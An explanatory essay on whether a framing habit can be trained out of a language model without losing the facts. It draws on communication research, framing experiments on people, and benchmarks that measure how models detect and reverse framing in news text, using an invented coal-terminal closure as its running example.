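# Can training remove an interpretive frame from a language model without removing the facts it organizes?

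## What a frame is, what a fact is, and where a model could hold each

In the study of communication, a frame is a pattern of selection and emphasis that steers an audience toward one account of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or credit, and what should happen next. Sociologists and psychologists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers on news and public opinion have since used it to explain how two accurate reports of the same event can leave readers with different views.

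Large language models learn from human writing, which is full of frames. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models also classify, summarize, rank and moderate news before most readers reach it. If a model habitually frames a certain kind of story the same way, its developer may want to remove that habit without removing the model's knowledge of the events. Whether that is possible depends on how far a frame can be separated from the facts it organizes.

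### One closure, two stories

Suppose that a coal terminal has closed in an invented port town, Harrow Point, and that public records confirm six things:

1. The terminal closed on June 30, 2023.
2. The port authority had voted five to two against renewing the operator's lease.
3. Shipments fell from 9 million tonnes of coal in 2014 to 4 million in 2022.
4. The terminal employed 412 people when it closed.
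5. Unemployment in the town rose from 5 percent to 8 percent in the year after the closure.
6. Fine dust at a school 600 meters away averaged 14 micrograms per cubic meter in the terminal's last year and 9 in the year after.

One reporter writes them up as a story about lost jobs:

> A port authority vote has put 412 people at the Harrow Point coal terminal out of work. The authority voted five to two not to renew the operator's lease, and the terminal closed on June 30, 2023. Within a year, unemployment in the town climbed from 5 to 8 percent. Shipments had slipped from 9 million tonnes in 2014 to 4 million in 2022, and average dust at a school 600 meters away has gone from 14 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter since the closure. None of that helps these families pay their mortgages, and the authority owes them a new tenant.

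Another writes them up as a story about public health:

> Children at a school 600 meters from the old Harrow Point coal terminal are breathing cleaner air. Fine dust there averaged 14 micrograms per cubic meter in the terminal's last year and 9 in the year after it closed on June 30, 2023. Shipments had already fallen from 9 million tonnes in 2014 to 4 million in 2022 when the port authority voted, five to two, to let the lease lapse. The terminal employed 412 people, and unemployment in the town has gone from 5 to 8 percent. But no child should have to breathe coal dust in class, and other ports should follow.

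Every number in both stories would pass a fact-check. The stories differ in what comes first, which figures get their own sentence, and the appeal at the end.

The usual vocabulary for such differences comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as picking out parts of "a perceived reality" and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make something salient by placing it early, repeating it, or tying it to a familiar symbol (the mortgage, the child in class).

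| Function | Jobs story | Health story |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Lost work and income | Coal dust at a school |
| Cause | The port authority's vote | The terminal |
| Moral judgement | The authority let families down | No child should breathe this |
| Remedy | Find a new tenant | Close other terminals |

Most real texts are less tidy than the table. According to Entman, a single sentence can perform several of the functions, many sentences perform none, and a frame need not include all four. What a text omits also matters as much as what it includes. The two Harrow Point stories are unusual because each reports the facts that suit the other's frame.

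Entman located frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. Reese (2001), in *Prologue--Framing public life*, objected that a frame is better understood as an abstract organizing principle, shared and persistent, and that a text contains only clues to it. If journalists see a protest march as a confrontation between marchers and police, they may leave the marchers' criticism of society out of the report even when there is room for it, because it no longer seems relevant. This matters for work on language models because a filter that deleted "mortgage" and "families" from a model's output would not change whatever made the model put the jobs first.

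### Equivalence and emphasis

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two ways researchers use the word "framing". Equivalence framing presents logically identical information in different words, such as 5 percent unemployment or 95 percent employment. Emphasis framing highlights some considerations over others, where a consideration is a belief that counts for or against a judgement. In Druckman's example, a speaker can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both kinds with smoking. "Quitting will lengthen your life" and "continuing will shorten it" are equivalent, while a warning about the smoker's own health and one about the family's health differ in emphasis.

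The boundary between equivalence and emphasis framing is sometimes unclear. Druckman discusses surveys in which people answer an identically worded question differently depending on the question before it. This resembles equivalence framing because the wording never changes, but Druckman classes it as closer to emphasis framing because the earlier question brings a new consideration to mind, in this case a norm of treating both sides alike.

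Some scholars want to keep only the narrow kind of framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, argue that Entman's definition is too loose to be useful. Emphasis framing changes a message's content as well as its presentation, so a change in opinion may only show that one message contained better arguments. Kunjar and colleagues reply that strictly equivalent wordings cover too little of what journalists do.

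Equivalence framing keeps the facts fixed by construction, but few of the frames that worry people about language models are equivalence frames. Emphasis framing usually changes which facts are included along with the frame. A real news story about jobs, for example, would probably have left out the school. As a compromise, the Harrow Point stories differ in emphasis but include the same six facts, which makes them a fairer test of removal than most pairs of newspaper articles would be.

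### Where the line is unclear

Here, a fact is a statement that someone can check without adopting the frame, such as a date, a quantity, or who did what. All six items about Harrow Point are facts in this sense. Much of what the two stories add is harder to classify as fact or frame.

"The vote cost 412 people their jobs" is a causal interpretation, and so part of a frame, but it is also true or false. Shipments had fallen by more than half before the closure. If the operator would have shut the terminal anyway, the sentence is false, and an economist with access to the operator's accounts might be able to show it. The health story's suggestion that the closure cleaned the air is also true or false, since a wetter year or a new bypass could also have lowered the reading. Removing causal interpretations from a model would therefore remove some true beliefs about the world. If the vote and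 the shrinking coal trade both contributed, however, a writer who mentions only one of them frames the closure without saying anything false.

Single words cause similar trouble. "Riot", for example, has conditions that a reporter can check, but it also condemns. In October 2020 the Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, advised journalists to take care with the word, which it defined as a wild or violent disturbance of the peace by a group. It did so partly because focusing on rioting and property damage rather than the grievance behind them had in the past stigmatized people protesting against lynching and police brutality. Al Tompkins, writing for the journalism institute Poynter (2021), judged that the attack on the US Capitol met the definition because someone had been shot, people had sprayed mace at police, and one person had tried to break into the House chamber.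 Tompkins granted that the event was also a protest, at least to begin with.

Philosophers call such words thick because they both describe and evaluate; "selfish" and "rude" are standard examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, philosophers have long disputed whether the description and the evaluation are separate components or inseparable. The best-known argument that they are inseparable derives from John McDowell. If "lewd" were a neutral description plus a negative evaluation, an outsider could learn exactly which things insiders call lewd without understanding why they disapprove. McDowell thinks an outsider could not do this, at least for new cases, and concludes that the two cannot be separated.

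The argument is weaker than it first appears. Stephan Burton analyzes thick words so that "selfish" would mean roughly "bad in a certain way, because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". On this analysis, description and evaluation are separate, but the description alone does not settle which acts count as selfish, so we should expect the outsider to fail. Evidence from ordinary speakers has not decided the matter. *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, which claims to be the first experiment on the question, reports results that could favor inseparability, but a difference between positive and negative words complicates them.

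Separating frames from facts is also difficult because facts depend on categories. *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (Camp, 2019) describes a perspective as an open-ended disposition to interpret. It governs which features of a subject are prominent (quickly noticed and recalled) and which are central (used to explain many others). In the jobs story, the figure of 412 is prominent and the vote is central. Camp holds that a perspective has no content of its own, so two people could share every belief about Harrow Point and still differ in perspective. That is encouraging for separability, but Camp adds that perspectives also influence basic beliefs by supplying the categories in which people form them. For example, anyone counting the terminal's workers has to decide whether to include the truck drivers who hauled coal there. Once that is decided, anyone can check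 the number, but a person who cares mainly about jobs and a person who cares mainly about dust may decide differently.

Separability therefore probably differs between Entman's four functions. Moral judgement looks easiest to remove. On a common view in ethics, no set of purely descriptive premises entails an evaluative conclusion, so a model could drop the verdict on the port authority and keep every premise that doesn't rely on thick words. Remedies combine recommendations with predictions. "The authority should find a new tenant" is a recommendation, but "a new tenant would bring the jobs back" is a prediction, and Entman counts predicted effects as part of the remedy. Problem definition asserts little but governs what seems relevant, so removing it risks leaving facts unmentioned. A model trained out of the health frame might still have the dust reading and never mention it. Causal interpretation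 should be the hardest to remove, because the same sentence can be both the frame and the fact. This ordering rests on argument alone, and testing it would require an experiment that scored the four functions separately.

### What a model computes and what it stores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, drawing on the tokens that came before. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. The model uses the final layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. It writes by picking one of these tokens and repeating the process.

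Training sets the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, which determine what each layer does to the list. In the first and longest phase of training, a program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next in some human text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a narrower purpose, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

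A model's activations change with every text, while its weights stay the same until somebody trains or edits it. If a user pastes the six facts about Harrow Point into a prompt, the model has them only in its activations, and a new conversation starts without them. If a developer fine-tunes the model on reports about Harrow Point, the facts can enter the weights, although no single weight stores the closing date. Frames can enter a model in the same two ways. A request to write for the union newsletter puts the jobs frame in the prompt, and the user can remove it by deleting the request. A frame that the model applies to every closure, whoever is asking, comes from the weights and is much harder to remove.

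### Knowledge, competence and disposition

Suppose a model does have that tendency. Three requests would reveal different things about the model. If asked how labor unions usually describe plant closures, it draws on knowledge about the jobs frame, including who uses it, what it stresses and how its critics reply. If asked to rewrite the health story as a jobs story, it shows framing competence, the ability to recognize, describe or produce a frame on request. If asked only to summarize the six facts in three sentences, it may put the lost jobs first, and do the same for a steelworks, a cannery and a coal mine. That is a framing disposition, a tendency to apply a frame without being asked.

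The aim is to remove the disposition and keep the competence. A model that also lost the competence would be less useful, because it couldn't explain why two newspapers disagree or help a reader spot slant, and there is no reason to expect it to be more neutral. Keeping the competence also considerably weakens McDowell's argument. McDowell's outsider cannot enter into the insiders' evaluations even in imagination. A model that can still produce the frame on request is not in that position, and might still apply "riot" correctly without being inclined to choose the word.

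People do something similar: as Camp notes, a reader of fiction or a participant in a political argument can try on a perspective without holding it. Camp also warns that there is not always a principled answer to whether someone is trying on a perspective or holds it; the best evidence is how wide a range of situations brings it out. A claim about a model's disposition is therefore a claim about many summaries of many events, and one slanted summary of Harrow Point shows very little.

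Competence also includes several abilities. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) separately tests whether three families of language models keep the facts of a news text, recognize its framing, and can undo that framing. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another, so researchers checking whether competence has survived need to specify which ability they tested.

A model's susceptibility to other people's frames is separate from its own disposition to use a frame. In Entman's terms, susceptibility concerns the model as a receiver, and disposition concerns it as a communicator. A model with no settled framing habit might still be easy to sway. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, which includes a study of 63,926 Chinese headlines, found that a headline's framing shifts models' judgements of how misleading and how severe a story is, across four independently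 developed model families.

It is less clear what a model without the disposition would do, because any order of the six facts in a three-sentence summary emphasizes some over others. Entman's remarks on balanced journalism suggest one answer, which is to make two or more interpretations equally salient, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story leaves the dominant frame in place. A weaker standard would accept some emphasis in every summary, as long as it followed from the user's question and did not favor the same interpretation regardless of the question.

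### Three senses of "separable"

Frames and facts are separable if one can change while the other stays fixed. They can be separable in texts, in activations or in training.

In texts, it means a writer can change the frame and keep the facts, as in the two Harrow Point stories, or change a fact (40 workers instead of 412) and keep the frame. Equivalence framing meets this condition by definition. A writer can make emphasis framing meet it with some effort, but causal interpretations sometimes fail it.

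A frame is separable from the facts in a model's activations if someone can change the activations that vary with the frame without changing how the model uses the facts. Being able to separate them in text does not guarantee this. A model that has seen dust readings almost entirely in stories about public health may represent the readings and the frame with overlapping patterns of activation, even though a careful writer can easily separate the two.

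Separability in training means that further training can reduce the disposition without changing knowledge or competence. Training typically rewards or penalizes what a model writes, and many different changes to the weights produce the same writing. A model might stop leading with lost jobs because the tendency is gone, or because it has learned a second tendency that suppresses the first whenever a request resembles the training examples. In the second case, its activations could still carry the jobs frame, and a request worded differently enough could bring the old summary back.

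## Do frames change people's judgements without changing their beliefs?

The jobs story and the health story about Harrow Point report the same six facts, but a reader could finish the first thinking that the port authority was wrong, or the second thinking that it was right. The story might change what the reader believes about the closure, or only how much each belief counts in the reader's judgement. If frames work only in the second way, then frames and facts are separable in people, who reason about the news, which would at least show that such separation is possible. Political psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly with news stories and questionnaires.

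### The weighting model

A common way to describe an attitude is as a weighted sum. Each consideration has a value *v*, which is positive if it counts in favor and negative if it counts against. It also has a weight *w*, which represents how much it matters to the judgement. The weights are never negative and add up to one:

attitude = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

In this model, facts and beliefs supply the considerations and their values, and a frame changes the weights.

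Suppose a resident is deciding whether a city should let a hate group hold a rally. The resident values free speech at +2 and public order at -3. One news story presents the rally as a free speech issue, and another as a public order issue.

| Frame | Weight on free speech | Weight on public order | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | 0.7 | 0.3 | (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × -3) = +0.5 |
| Public order | 0.3 | 0.7 | (0.3 × 2) + (0.7 × -3) = -1.5 |

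The resident moves from mild support to clear opposition without learning anything new about the group, the police or the route. The resident's support turns into opposition when the weight they give to free speech drops below 0.6.

The weighting model also limits how far a frame can shift an attitude. Because the weights add up to one, this resident's attitude cannot rise above +2 or fall below -3. A story that pushed it to -4 must have changed one of the values or added a consideration.

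New beliefs can reverse a judgement too. Suppose the resident reads that several people were hurt at the group's last rally, and the value of public order drops to -6. Even with the free speech weights, the attitude is now 1.4 - 1.8 = -0.4. So an experimenter who asks only whether people support the rally can't tell whether a story changed their weights or their beliefs.

The values are a simplification. For example, -3 combines how likely the resident thinks disorder is with how bad it would be, and only the likelihood is a belief that someone could check.

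### Evidence that frames change the weights

The best-known support for the weighting model comes from experiments that the political scientists Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley published in 1997. Slothuus (2008) recounts in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* that they and others found the same pattern on civil liberties, welfare policy, adoption reform and doctor-assisted suicide. In such experiments, participants receive a framed message, give their opinion and rate how important various considerations are. The researchers then check whether the ratings differ between frames, whether they predict opinions, and whether the frame's effect on opinions shrinks once the analysis accounts for the ratings.

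The main rival explanation at the time was accessibility, the idea that people judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. In a classic experiment that Druckman describes, participants memorized flattering words, such as "adventurous", or unflattering ones, such as "reckless". Then, in what they thought was an unrelated study, they read about a man who had driven in a demolition derby. Those who had memorized the flattering words judged him more kindly. Druckman points out that this experiment didn't involve framing an issue, and that Nelson, Oxley and their colleagues found no evidence that framing works this way. Their participants seemed to think deliberately about which considerations mattered more. Under either explanation people would keep their beliefs, but someone who weighs considerations deliberately can decide that a frame has emphasized the wrong one.

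Frames can also change the weight people give to different considerations without changing their final opinion, and a survey that records only support and opposition would not detect this. Druckman cites work by Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders on white Americans' views of affirmative action. When Kinder and Sanders framed the policy as an undeserved advantage for Black Americans, opposition rested largely on racial considerations such as prejudice. When they framed it as reverse discrimination, participants still opposed it, but their opposition depended on how much they thought it threatened their own group's interests.

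### Frames that change beliefs as well

Slothuus doubted that frames work only by changing how much weight people give to considerations they already have. A story that presents a rally as a threat to public order may give a new consideration to a reader who had never thought of rallies as dangerous, while leading another reader to give more weight to a familiar one.

To test this, Slothuus ran an experiment in 2004 with students at Danish folk high schools, which offer non-degree courses, mostly to young adults. The final comparison included 328 people. Participants read one of two newspaper articles about a real government bill to cut welfare benefits after six months, or an unrelated article about terrorism. One version presented the bill as a way to get people into work ("More people to be forced into jobs"), and the other as a cause of poverty ("New bill creates more poverty"). Both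 versions gave the same account of the bill, including how much money families and single people could lose, and mentioned each side's main argument.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the bill was 0.55 after the job article, 0.36 after the poverty article and 0.44 after the unrelated one. Some of this difference looks like reweighting, since readers of the job article rated incentives to work as more important (0.78 against 0.70) and the principle that nobody should live in poverty as less important (0.86 against 0.91). But their beliefs also differed, as they were more inclined to attribute welfare receipt to recipients' own failings, such as not trying hard enough to find work (0.46 against 0.39). Belief in outside causes, such as bad luck or a weak economy, hardly differed.

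Slothuus then split the participants by how many of six political knowledge questions they answered correctly, and separately by how strongly they felt about economic equality.

| Readers | Difference in support between the two frames | What carried the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Least politically aware | 0.11, not statistically significant | No clear effect |
| Moderately aware | 0.31 | Importance and beliefs |
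| Most aware | 0.16 | Importance only |
| Weak values on equality | 0.20 | Importance and beliefs |
| Strong values on equality | 0.10, not statistically significant | No clear effect |

The pattern makes sense because people who follow politics closely have probably heard both arguments before, so an article can only remind them which one to stress. But the groups were small (only 49 people in the least aware group), and failing to detect a change in beliefs among 88 well-informed readers doesn't show that there wasn't one. Like earlier studies, Slothuus measured importance and beliefs only after people had read the articles, so the results are differences between groups rather than changes within individuals. Importance and beliefs together explained less than half of the frame's effect on opinion.

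The quotations in the two articles may have changed readers' beliefs. Both articles gave the same details of the bill, but they quoted people who disagreed about why people are on welfare. In the job article, the employment minister said that some people flatly refuse to take a job. In the poverty article, the head of a social services association said that most recipients are motivated but lack the skills employers want. Both are causal interpretations that can be investigated. A reader who blamed recipients more after reading the minister's quotation had accepted a claim about why people are on welfare. The experiment therefore fits the suspicion that causal interpretation is the hardest part of a frame to separate from facts, although it did not compare Entman's four functions.

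### Is emphasis framing just information?

Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object that emphasis framing may just be persuasion by different arguments, and their objection applies directly to this experiment. It also applies to an example Druckman takes from Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault. People tend to support government spending on the poor when asked about it as a way to help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when told that taxes will rise. Someone who hadn't thought about taxes learns something from the second version of the question.

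Nelson similarly argued that "framing" should refer only to messages that reorganize what people already know. Slothuus replied that this defines a frame by its effect. The same article would then be a frame for one reader and an argument for another. It seems better to define a frame by what is in the text, and test by experiment how it affects a reader's beliefs and the weight they give to different considerations. Restricting the term to equivalence framing would avoid this problem but exclude most of the framing that politicians and reporters do.

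A later working paper by Thomas Leeper and Slothuus (2015), subtitled "How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions", gives the objection more support. If that is right, some of what researchers have credited to emphasis came from the different facts and arguments in the competing messages. In a language model, frames that work mainly by selecting information would be easy to counter by supplying the missing facts, but it would be harder to say what there was to remove besides the facts.

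Equivalence framing is a cleaner test because both versions describe the same outcomes. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One program will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent of participants chose the certain option. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programs in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600), only 22 percent chose the certain option.

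This is a large change in judgement with no change in the stated facts, but it is not good evidence for the weighting model. The considerations are the same in both versions, and people seem to value an outcome differently when they think of it as a loss. Druckman also reports that this problem produces one of the largest framing effects on record, and that the effect is fragile. One team reproduced it when they called the task a medical research problem, but found no effect when they called it a statistical one.

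Druckman's version of the experiment shows that other information, such as a party label, can greatly reduce a frame's effect. When the options were simply "Program A" and "Program B", 68 percent of participants chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 24 percent did in the "die" version, a gap of 44 percentage points. When Druckman labeled the certain option as the program of the participant's own party and the gamble as the other party's, 74 and 59 percent chose the certain option, a gap of 15 points. With the labels swapped, the gap was 11 points.

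Logically equivalent statements may communicate different things. In a review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different information. For example, a surgeon who says "90 percent survive" rather than "10 percent die" may be hinting that the operation is safer than the patient fears. A patient who takes the hint has formed a new belief. Equivalence framing can therefore change a listener's beliefs even though the stated facts stay the same.

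A frame may also change one part of a judgement without changing another. Amy Lerman and colleagues tested equivalent descriptions of real social problems and of policies to address them. Describing how common a problem was in negative rather than positive terms changed how serious people thought it was. But describing a policy as reducing bad outcomes rather than increasing good ones did not change support for it.

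### How large the effects are

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people encountered competing frames.

For equivalence framing, the closest comparison is *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, which pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The experiments described the same choice by its good or bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different people saw the two versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, the average person in one group would score higher than about 69 percent of the other group. The two meta-analyses cover different kinds of judgement, so they can't show whether equivalence or emphasis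 framing is stronger. Both measure how far judgements move, so they also can't show whether beliefs change too.

### What the weighting model predicts

If a system, human or artificial, stored values and weights separately, changing the frame would alter its judgement of the rally but not its answer to a factual question, such as how many people were hurt last time.

Changing a fact would also have a predictable effect. If new information lowered the value of public order from -3 to -4, the attitude would fall by 0.3 under the free speech frame and by 0.7 under the public order frame. Each drop equals the weight on public order because the value fell by one. An experimenter could therefore estimate the weights by changing one fact at a time and measuring the change in judgement, without relying on people's reports of what they consider important.

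Removing a frame would mean resetting the weights, and the weighting model doesn't determine what to reset them to. Equal weights give the resident an attitude of -0.5, which is opposition rather than neutrality. That result also depends on how someone divides up the considerations. Splitting public order into two considerations, injuries and property damage, each with a value of -3, would change the equal-weight attitude to about -1.3.

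A system with inseparable frames might store only the products. Under the free speech frame, it would store +1.4 for free speech and -0.9 for public order. But -0.9 could represent a serious danger that counts for little (0.3 × -3) or a minor one that counts for a lot (0.9 × -1). Shrinking that number to weaken the frame would also make the danger look milder.

We can't tell from the experiments on people which arrangement, if either, a language model uses. Their subjects receive a frame, whereas a framing disposition belongs to the communicator. A large language model may most resemble Slothuus's best-informed readers, because its training text has already given it both sides' arguments, but this is only an analogy. The model's judgements about rallies would not settle the matter either, since separate values and weights can produce the same judgements as stored products. To tell the two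 apart, an experimenter has to vary the frame and the facts independently.

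## Measuring a frame while the facts stay fixed

To vary the frame and the facts independently, an experimenter needs a reliable way to tell which frame a text has. Communication researchers usually begin with a codebook, a manual that defines each frame and gives examples. Several people then label the same articles, and the researchers check how well the labels agree. If agreement is high enough, the researchers can use the labeled articles to train a classifier, a program that assigns frames to new articles.

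### From codebook to classifier

In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (2014), Boydstun, Card and colleagues introduced what became the most common codebook in computational work on frames. It has 15 broad categories, such as economics, morality, and health and safety, which together should cover any policy issue. The same team's updated *Policy Frames Codebook* (2020) puts employment under economics, the effects of breathing polluted air under health and safety, and any political vote under political. Both Harrow Point stories would probably fall under all three categories, because each mentions the jobs, the dust and the vote. They would differ in their primary frame, the one the audience is most likely to remember.

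For *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) had 19 undergraduates apply the codebook to thousands of articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 US newspapers. The students highlighted the passages that suggested each frame, then chose a primary frame for the whole article. Two students who read the same 2006 Denver Post editorial marked exactly the same passages as economic, but one labeled the opening paragraph as policy prescription and the other as public opinion.

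Because two people who guessed would sometimes agree by luck, researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If annotators disagree on 20 percent of articles, and chance would produce disagreement on 80 percent, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) reports that alpha never rose above 0.70 for the primary frame in the Media Frames Corpus. It averaged between 0.08 and 0.23 for the exact passages that students highlighted. Card and colleagues regard much of this disagreement as legitimate, since one article can suggest different frames to different readers. A classifier therefore often has no single right answer to match.

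*Framing Unpacked* (Khanehzar, Cohn and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best classifiers' accuracy on the corpus's immigration articles rose from 57 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2021. Those classifiers learned from thousands of labeled examples. Researchers now often skip that training and instead give a large language model the codebook and ask it for a label.

Daffara and colleagues compared the two approaches on US articles from the corpus and on 300 Brazilian news articles, which a Brazilian and a Portuguese student had labeled using a shortened version of the codebook.

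| Method | Accuracy, US articles | Accuracy, Brazilian articles |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common frame | 21% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on US articles | 67% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, given the codebook | 46% | 59% |

The trained classifier did much better on US articles than on Brazilian ones. GPT-4o's better result on the Brazilian articles may be partly due to easier scoring, since an answer counted as correct if it matched either student's label. GPT-4o was also less accurate on the frames that US annotators found hard to agree on. This suggests that some of its errors come from vague definitions, which a stronger model would not fix.

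The codebook worked fairly well in Brazil, with an alpha of 0.78 after the two students discussed their disagreements. But they never used the cultural identity category, used six others fewer than 20 times each, and tended to choose general ones such as economics instead. Background knowledge also affected the labeling. The Portuguese student took *bolsas* in a headline about scholarships to mean the stock exchange, and labeled the article as economic.

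More recent work also suggests that models have difficulty detecting frames. In a study of news about the 2022 mpox epidemic, Kunjar and colleagues found that human coders consistently outperformed large language models, and that smaller trained models sometimes did too. In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to separate plain chronology from persuasive uses of time. "Inflation rose by 2% in 2024" is chronology, while a sentence saying that inflation has been rising for years, "signaling policy failure", contains a frame. Agreement on whether a sentence contained any such framing (alpha) was 0.61 in English and 0.72 in German, so people can distinguish fact from frame here with moderate consistency. Models trained on the annotators' labels did substantially better than models given only instructions.

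### The topic confound

A classifier with a high score may be detecting topics rather than frames. Economic frames are common in stories about the economy, so a classifier that looks for words like "wages" and "taxes" would often give the right answer. Frermann, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions*, complain that most computational work takes a "topic-like view on frames". *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a fact-checking tool that displays the output of its framing classifier under the label "Topic".

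Broad categories make the problem worse. *Framing in the Presence of Supporting Data* (2024) points out that a label like "economic" doesn't capture how a news story presents the economy. "Unemployment has fallen to 5 percent" and "One worker in 20 still can't find a job" would both get that label.

Testing a classifier on a single issue removes part of the confound. Khanehzar and colleagues used only immigration articles, so their classifier could not have reached 70 percent by telling immigration from smoking. But a story about farm wages and a story about an arrest at the border describe different events, even though both are about immigration. Balancing the sample does not solve this problem. *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) uses 50 texts for each of 14 frames, which stops a classifier from scoring well by guessing the common frames, but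 each frame can still come with its own subject matter.

Another option is to look for the same frame across different issues. *Issue Framing in Online Discussion Fora* (2019) includes a commenter who argues that same-sex marriage saves money, which is an economic frame on an issue that isn't mainly economic. If a classifier trained on immigration detects that frame, it can't be relying on words about immigrants, though it might still be relying on the word "money".

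The strongest comparison uses two texts that report the same facts about the same event and differ only in the frame. A program that only detected topics could not tell the Harrow Point stories apart. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* applies this design to headlines about 30 real and 30 invented events, and adds 29 pairs of headlines from actual news coverage. Headlines with stronger emotional language raised models' ratings of an event's severity by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Supplying the body of the article reduced the distortion by 54 to 80 percent. Much of the effect therefore depended on the model having little information besides the headline, which fits the suspicion that frames often work by limiting information.

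Emotion is also a confound. In *Decoding News Narratives*, Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024) found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, tended to mistake emotional language for framing. For example, it classified a headline introducing a list of people killed in mass shootings as framed because the headline evoked sadness. If one version of a paired item is sadder as well as different in emphasis, researchers can't tell which change a model responded to. GPT-4's answers also depended heavily on how the request was worded. One rewording lowered its F1 score from 65 to 47 out of 100. F1 combines how many of the framed headlines a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

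### The controlled inversion test

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* extends the paired design by recording every change that adds a frame to a text, so that a model's attempt to undo the frame can be scored against the record.

The test starts from 60 English news articles, each cut to between 180 and 260 words. Each article has a list of 6 to 10 atomic facts, which are single statements that can be checked separately, like the six about Harrow Point. A language model, GLM-5.2, then rewrote each article to favor or disfavor one of the people or organizations in it, using one of three methods, called operators. The examples here are invented.

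| Operator | What changes | Harrow Point example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative words | Two, four or six word choices | "Unemployment rose" becomes "unemployment soared" |
| Agency | One, two or three changes to who is the grammatical subject or gets quoted prominently | "The authority voted against renewing the lease" becomes "The operator lost its lease in a vote" |
| Order of information | Anything from one local move to a new lead and structure | The dust reading moves from the last sentence to the first |

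Three operators at three strengths give nine versions of each article, or 540 in all. GLM-5.2 had to list its edits and could not add or drop facts, change names or numbers, or introduce causal claims. Every version then passed a check that the facts were intact and only the intended operator had changed.

Three other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6, each did two tasks. In the first, the model read an article and reported whether its presentation had a problem and, if so, what kind and whom it favored. The instructions said there might be no problem. In the second, the model received the altered article and its own diagnosis, and wrote a faithful version with as little framing as possible. It had no access to the original article, the list of facts or the list of edits.

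The test scores the rewrites with two measures. Factual preservation compares the words and numbers in the rewrite with those in the list of facts, using a fixed rule, and a perfect match scores 1. The reversal rate is

reversal rate = recorded edits that the rewrite undid ÷ all recorded edits

If GLM-5.2 changed six words and the rewrite undid three of those changes, the reversal rate is 0.5.

| Model | Correctly identified the operator and direction | False alarms on unaltered articles | Factual preservation | Reversal rate |
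|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13% | 17% | 0.840 | 0.044 |
| Qwen-Plus | 13% | 25% | 0.834 | 0.068 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 31% | 75% | 0.837 | 0.054 |

The models kept most of the facts and reversed about one edit in 20. Changes to the order of information were the hardest to reverse, with reversal rates between 0.01 and 0.04. Stronger framing was easier to reverse, but no model's reversal rate reached 0.09 on the strongest versions. Letting the models reason at length before answering made no consistent difference.

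Recognizing the frame helped only slightly. Models undid 7.1 percent of edits (75 of 1,052) when they had correctly identified both the operator and the direction, and 4.9 percent (139 of 2,832) when they had not. Even this small gain may not come from recognition. The articles that models diagnosed correctly contained 3.5 edits on average, compared with 2.2 in the others, and heavily edited articles were easier both to diagnose and to reverse.

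### What the low reversal rate means

The rewrites mostly left both the facts and the frame in place. This doesn't show that the models can keep facts but can't remove frames, because a model that copied the altered article would also keep the facts and undo none of the edits. DeepSeek did something close to this in one example, where it correctly reported that the order of information favored one side and then left the order as it was. To show that a model can separate the frame from the facts, a rewrite would have to change the frame a lot and the facts very little.

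The way the test was built is better evidence that frames and facts can be separated. GLM-5.2 produced 540 altered articles whose facts passed the check, so a writer, here a language model, can vary frames and facts independently in text. But this was easier than it would be in ordinary journalism, because the rules barred adding causal claims or omitting facts, which is where frames and facts are hardest to separate.

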